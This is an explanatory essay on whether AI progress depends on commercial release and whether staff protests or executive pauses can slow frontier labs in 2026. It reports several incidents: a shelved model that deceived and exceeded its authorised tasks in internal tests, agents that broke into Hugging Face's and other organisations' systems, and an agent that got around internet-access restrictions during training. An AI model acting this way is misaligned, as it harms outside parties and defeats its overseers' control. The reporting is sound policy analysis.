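Google's researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT came out. Meena's successor, LaMDA, had 137 billion parameters, over 50 times as many. Google funded both and kept them from the public, apart from a limited trial of LaMDA in 2022, but the chatbots still improved. LaMDA's developers paid people to talk with it and rate its answers, then trained it on the ratings. This gave them some of the feedback that customers might have provided.

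Hired raters can judge an answer, but they may not know what customers will ask. OpenAI could collect real requests because it was selling access to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI combined such requests with examples and rankings from about 40 contractors to train a model called InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on academic collections of tasks, which did not look much like what customers wanted. This is good evidence that release can help a developer build a better model, although the contractors did much of the work and the improvement can't all be attributed to customers' requests.

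Google may also have lost some of its researchers by waiting. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on its chatbots, left in 2021 to found Character.AI, reportedly out of frustration that Google would not release their work. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back.

### Models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and had gone beyond its authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant.

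OpenAI gave up the sales and feedback that GPT-6.1 would have brought, but it was still selling GPT-6. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027.

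OpenAI therefore didn't need to sell GPT-6.1 before it could finish GPT-6.2, although outsiders can't tell how much the new model owes to the shelved one. Nor did the decision sacrifice profit for research. If Amodei is right that businesses want models they can control, shelving GPT-6.1 may have protected later sales. OpenAI also knew that delay could hurt its competitive position, as *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September pause in training came at "a real competitive cost".

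In October OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It gave the papers away, and gained publicity and a better idea of what the model could do. Many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Developers can use a proof checker to see whether a model has succeeded without needing customers, much as they could use the score in Dota. No program can judge as reliably whether a slide presentation looks professional, one of the improvements OpenAI advertised in GPT-6.2, so developers probably need customers more for office work than for mathematics.

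OpenAI's chief scientist linked its mathematical results to a measure that doesn't depend on sales. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their base models by how well they predict text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, p₂ to the second and so on, its score over n tokens is

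log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means that the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice among e^0.91 ≈ 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.76 reduces that number to about 2.1. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI says groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model that scored about 0.76, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI measured the scores on company code that it had kept out of training, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

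Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Scores were much better by GPT-6.2 and better again for OpenAI's next internal model, so OpenAI already had a base model ahead of anything it sold. But perplexity misses improvements from later training, which probably account for most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The test also used little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

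### Companies with nothing to sell

After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which promised to work on a single product, a safe system far more capable than people. It published no research for two years. By 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no revenue or product, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Nvidia bought a substantial stake in July 2026. SSI said the money would let it expand its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

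These investors were willing to go without revenue for now, but they still wanted to make a profit. Nvidia can also profit from SSI's chip orders, as it can from Anthropic's.

In August 2026 an investor said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a launch could be close. SSI does not appear to have released a model since. Outsiders can't measure what it has achieved without a model or published research. Its funding shows that investors will pay for research without sales, but not that the research has made AI more capable.

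SSI is one of many such companies. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 research start-ups founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product, so at least 19 had not. SSI had raised $8 billion. If the total includes all of that, the other 28 had raised about $15 billion.

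Some of these companies have started selling. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and then launched Tinker, a service for customising AI models. Not all of them publish their work either, as only slightly more than half had released any code.

The 29 start-ups had raised $23 billion, enough to pay for many researchers and a good deal of computing, but OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 alone were more than twice that. Investors have funded companies without products, but on a much smaller scale than companies with customers.

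### Using a model instead of selling it

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a month on research and has a new model that makes the research 1.5 times as fast. It doesn't have enough processors to both sell the model and use it fully. If it keeps the model for its own staff, it will do 18 months of research in a year, and the extra six months would have cost $6 billion at the old pace. If it sells the model instead, it will make $4 billion after costs. Keeping the model looks like the better choice, but the developer still has to find $12 billion for the year's research, and an unreleased model brings in no revenue.

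The best public evidence on how much internal use helps comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

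In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's models had kept improving, perhaps faster than before, while customers had no access to the latest ones.

METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Compute could still have contributed to progress by growing at its usual rate. Both the speed-up and AI's share of it are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models put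 it at 1.4. The index covers only well-specified tasks, which may be easier to improve on than vaguer office work.

Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So Anthropic was protecting a commercial advantage even with models it hadn't released.

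In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

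Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This need not contradict a doubling of progress. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, a job that took 100 days will take

45 + 55/12 ≈ 50 days

The comparisons also use different baselines. Staff imagined working without any AI, while METR compared recent progress with a period when Anthropic already used AI. People also often misjudge their own productivity, and may count work they would never have bothered to do without AI.

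In September Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

OpenAI has been more cautious about how much AI speeds up its research. It said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026 than before, but that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. If that is right, the improvement came largely from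 money OpenAI had spent earlier, while it was selling other models and telling investors to expect much higher sales.

### The missing test

The table shows what each developer went without. Where a company held back a model, the table covers only that model, because the company still sold its other products.

| Case | Present revenue | Expected revenue | User feedback | Use in the company's own research |
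|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a non-profit | None | None promised to donors | Little | Little |
| DeepMind before its purchase | Almost none | Kept | Little | Little |
| DeepMind under Google, to 2022 | Little from outside the group | Kept | Little from outside the group | Some |
| Google's early chatbots | None | Kept | Mostly from hired raters | Little |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Kept | None from customers | Unclear |
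| OpenAI's mathematics model | None | Kept | None from customers | Unclear |
| SSI | None | Kept | None | Unknown |
| Anthropic's unreleased models | None | Kept | From staff only | Kept |

Only OpenAI's years as a non-profit come close to testing whether capability keeps rising when no revenue is expected. OpenAI made real progress on a small budget, but it relied on other companies' commercial spending. The first GPT used Google's Transformer and ran on chips that Nvidia had developed for profit. OpenAI then turned to investors to pay for more computing.

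A developer can therefore build several models in a row without releasing any of them. But this doesn't settle whether progress would continue if everyone stopped expecting AI to make money, and any slowdown might take a while to appear. Anthropic's share sale in November, for example, raised more than its computing bills for the next twelve months. If its customers and investors all disappeared tomorrow, it could probably keep improving Claude for much of the following year.

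## Whether researchers or companies can change the pace

A developer would get into trouble much sooner if it lost its researchers than if it lost its customers, because researchers design the training runs and work out what went wrong in earlier ones. This gives them some power over their employers, and in 2026 many researchers tried to use it to slow AI down.

Economists call such conflicts principal-agent problems. The company (the principal) pays the engineer (the agent) to act on its behalf, but she has her own aims and the company can't see everything she does. Suppose her manager asks her to train a model to work for days without supervision, and she thinks this is dangerous. She could spend a month on it half-heartedly and report that her method failed. Her manager would find it hard to tell that she hadn't really tried, because many experiments fail even when researchers do their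 best.

Companies respond by supervising people more closely or by giving them a stake in the results. If an engineer holds $5 million of shares and a slower schedule would cut their value by a tenth, slowing down would cost her $500,000. Employees have the same problem with executives. Someone who joins a company for its mission relies on them to pursue it but can't see what they promise investors.

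### What each side can do

A researcher who disagrees with her employer can leave, refuse a task, complain in public or organise with colleagues. The company will take her complaints more seriously if it thinks she might leave and knows she would be hard to replace. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep top researchers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*).

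Job applicants have some influence too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, supports the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about what recruits want.

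The company owns the processors and the half-trained models, so a researcher who leaves can't take them with her. It can also reassign her, dismiss her, or write a contract that makes it expensive to speak out. In 2024 OpenAI told departing staff they had to promise not to criticise it to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press found out about it. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a 2026 article in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 that summarises interviews from New York Magazine, Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end.

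### Two protests that succeeded

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US defence department use AI to pick out objects in drone footage. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. They had nothing material to gain, and about a dozen people resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons.

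The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, a small sum for Google, though executives had hoped it would lead to larger ones. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons. The protest kept Google out of one kind of business for several years. The employees had not asked Google to slow its AI research, and the protest did not slow it.

OpenAI's staff had much more at stake in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

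Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who hoped to sell $2 million of shares had a strong financial reason to sign, whatever she thought of him. She might also have signed out of loyalty, or because nearly everyone else had.

These employees overruled the people who were legally in charge, which no other group of AI researchers has managed so quickly. But they probably helped keep AI moving fast. Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed as interim chief executive, had said that September that if AI was advancing at a speed of 10, he would prefer 1 or 2. A rich company was also ready to hire all of the roughly 700 employees and give them computing power, and people who want AI to slow down can't expect a similar offer from a competitor.

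### Staff who asked for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) says they wanted the US government to have tools to slow AI if necessary. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC11, 2026) says they asked for more, that the government slow development so that safety and security measures could catch up. The number of signatories later rose above 1,300.

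The signatories addressed the government because a rule that applied to every developer would leave each company's position in the race roughly unchanged. They took some financial risk, since many presumably owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, but they didn't have to stop working. Trump rejected a slowdown in September.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, went further and announced his resignation on 7 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which is close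 to the excuse Hinton had once used to console himself.

Coxon told New York Magazine that he made up his mind after hearing Anthropic's research plans for the next year. He had expected society to take superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seriously as it came closer. Instead, some of the people he spoke to no longer expected governments to act in time.

He left when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave him a financial reason to stay. He had worked there for only about four months, so outsiders can't tell how much he gave up. In November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, which makes it harder to argue that he spoke out for money.

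Two of Coxon's senior colleagues publicly supported some of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, known as alignment, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both still worked at Anthropic. Coxon's resignation brought his concerns to a much larger audience, but Anthropic could continue the research without him.

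### Arguments inside OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers have had more visible success in influencing the company's politics. Brockman, its president, cancelled a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some of them openly criticised the group. Researchers and other employees also told Axios that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

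One person close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company. That suggests the researchers had real influence, though a White House official praised OpenAI as a partner. The company said its policy depended on what it saw in its technology. Curi also reports a less flattering explanation, that executives had noticed a political backlash against AI, concluded that some regulation was inevitable, and tried to get rules they could accept. If so, they might have backed both bills even if their staff had said nothing.

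On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation that was helping to analyse OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Yeni Safak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had often posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* cites a BBC report that OpenAI had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

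Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI might have dismissed them for the same thing even if they had never spoken about safety. Their colleagues could still reasonably decide to be more careful about talking to outside experts. A researcher who wants to warn the public convincingly often needs evidence her employer has a right to keep secret.

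David Robinson left OpenAI around the same time, after three and a half years. He had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier releases. In an article for The Atlantic, he described a culture of constant sprinting, in which people assumed they could fix problems after the fact. He and his colleagues were so busy getting from one release to the next that they had little time to consider fundamental changes.

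### Why former staff gave up on persuasion

On 5 October, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of AI, others objected to military work, and others thought they could study AI's effects on jobs better from outside. According to 不懂经, most had known about the dangers when they joined but had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

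Kokotajlo said OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to people and agreeing with them, and then did nothing. He also described a kind of moral debt. The companies said they needed power so they could later make AI safer, but they gained that power by building the technology that worried them. They could postpone using it for safety as long as a competitor was still advancing.

Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, saw them reach the same decision by different arguments. He said that OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and argued that it had to keep up with its competitors because they were irresponsible. If he is right, a researcher who persuades her managers that AI is dangerous may only give them another reason to hurry.

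Eight people who left are a poor sample of everyone who tried to change a company from inside, because those who succeeded had less reason to leave and might have described their experience to the magazine more positively. Coxon's account of Anthropic also suggests that its staff were unusually easy to direct. They argued a great deal but would quickly take less interesting and less prestigious jobs if the company's mission seemed to require it.

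### When companies slow themselves down

Executives can slow a company down much more directly than their staff can, but they can't easily slow its competitors. Suppose A is two months ahead of B and both improve at the same rate. If A stops for three months, B reaches A's old level after two months and then passes it. The best AI in the world is therefore only two months behind where it would have been. In general, if the leader stops for D months and is L months ahead,

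delay to the frontier = min(D, L)

A company that isn't ahead doesn't delay the frontier at all by stopping. (The formula ignores copying. If B depends on A's models for ideas or training data, B will slow down too, and the delay will be longer.)

Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 fits this reasoning. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Semafor reported, it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors. A pause without a lead would do little for the world and a lot of harm to Anthropic. But the old promise applied even when keeping it would hurt the company, and the new condition gives every company in a close race an excuse to continue.

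Both leading companies paused some work later that year after serious incidents. In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. After its own models broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Nolan reports that the two companies acted partly in response to the July letter. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

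OpenAI paused again in September, when an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. This time OpenAI stopped most training and testing in which its most capable models used tools such as a web browser. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra soon afterwards but released GPT-6.2 in November. These pauses show that a company can stop quickly when its executives are alarmed. Nobody outside the company can say how much the pauses delayed GPT-6.2.

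### Amodei's two essays

Amodei called for a more lasting change on 12 September, five days after Coxon's announcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and the growing role of AI in building its own successors. He thought calls to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two would be valuable.

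Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman promised to match it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also supported Amodei, but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

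China was less welcoming. The Global Times, a state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development. Trump also opposed it, so the companies had to rely on voluntary steps. Mowshowitz writes that companies let the evaluators in but did not give them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

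On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay would give Anthropic time to make the model safer and harder to steal, and that no incident had caused the delay. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

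Outsiders have to take the dates on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the company probably did delay something. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages anyway. In that case, it would have given up little by delaying.

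Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the one before. Using the old model for another 14 days then costs about

14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days

of research per model. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which would cost 12 to 18 days on the same assumption. Anthropic exempts research on safety and security, and it decides which projects count.

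Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that the best American developers are no more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By the formula above, even a pause by every American company would delay the world's best AI by no more than about a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small will take many years, and concludes that companies can't do it without an agreement between countries. He still wants companies to pause as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

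### How much one departure matters

In an interview published in December 2025, Jany Hejuan Zhao asked Hinton whether he regretted his part in pushing humanity into danger. "If I hadn't been around, things might have been delayed a week or two," he said (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He contrasted this with the work of Newton and Einstein, whose absence he thought might have delayed progress by decades. Hinton said he didn't feel very guilty, which is easier when he believes his influence was small.

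Different people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that once the necessary knowledge existed, somebody was likely to take the next step. Robert Merton later suggested that even many discoveries made by only one person would have been made by others if the first person hadn't published.

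Such lists can't show how common this is, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Critics have also objected that some entries group quite different inventions together. And two people may make the same discovery ten years apart, so losing the first would cause a long delay.

The history of neural networks gives Hinton some support. Other people invented backpropagation independently, and in 2011, a year before AlexNet, a group in Switzerland won image-recognition contests with deep networks trained on graphics processors. Still, a delay of a week or two seems too short for the decades when very few people believed in neural networks. That estimate is more plausible for a researcher today, who works alongside thousands of others on problems that everyone considers important.

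The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened after eminent life scientists died early. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and some of their papers were very influential. The loss of a leading scientist can therefore slow one line of research and make room for another.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what resignations could do to a laboratory. Suppose its output varies with the square root of its number of researchers, because they share computing power and partly duplicate one another's work. If 10 per cent leave, output falls to

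√0.9 ≈ 0.95

of its old level, so the laboratory slows by about 5 per cent. The next table shows the effect of larger and smaller losses.

| Researchers who leave | Loss of output | Extra time needed for a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2 days |
| 10% | 5% | 3 weeks |
| 25% | 13% | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 29% | 22 weeks |

The square root is only an assumption, but it makes resignations easier to compare with decisions by executives. A laboratory that stopped all research for six weeks would lose about as much time as one that lost a fifth of its researchers for a year. Anthropic stopped only pretraining, so it lost less. Even so, a chief executive can order a six-week pause far more easily than a fifth of the researchers can organize to leave.

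The calculation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Suppose only five people in a laboratory of 1,000 know how to rescue a very large training run. If all five leave, the laboratory loses about one day a year according to the formula. But if the next run has to wait three months while their colleagues learn the job, the laboratory could lose most of that time. Marks wrote that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, the people whose departure would slow the laboratory most may also have the strongest reasons to consider leaving.

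The effect also depends on where the departing researchers go. If 10 per cent of A's researchers join an equally large competitor, A slows by about 5 per cent and the competitor speeds up by about 5 per cent, so the field hardly slows. If 10 per cent leave every company and stop working on capabilities, all the companies slow together and nobody overtakes the leader. Coxon's former colleagues would therefore have much more effect if they acted with people at OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. The 1,300 signatories were such a group, but they hadn't agreed to refuse any work.

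### Influence over policy and over speed

Curi concluded that by October some researchers had become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over safety and regulation. This is plausible, since Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July letter and linked to the letter in his essay. Executives also now have to justify to their own staff a decision not to slow down, when previously they had to justify slowing down.

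There is much less evidence that researchers have changed the speed of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before during a period that included the letter and several public resignations. Progress might have been even faster without the protests, since Nolan says the August pauses were partly a response to the letter. But those pauses were short, and they also followed alarming incidents that would have given executives a reason to act anyway.

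By November, more staff were worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with over two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their newest internal models, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to its pretraining delay.

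These sources also described a debate about keeping the most advanced models inside the companies. This would probably satisfy some of the staff who worry about release, but it might not slow progress in capability much, since a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The warnings reached politicians. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Researchers may affect the pace most by helping to bring about a law that binds every developer, because resignations and voluntary delays leave other developers free to continue. Amodei also wants such a law, but he and his staff could disagree about how strict it should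 be, because he has ruled out the full stop that some employees want.

Researchers may also have less time to use their power than they think. They can put pressure on a company only while it needs them, and Anthropic estimated that Claude already led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August. Coxon fears that researchers may soon need only to tell a model to do good research and let it run. If that happens, a company could lose most of its researchers and hardly slow down.
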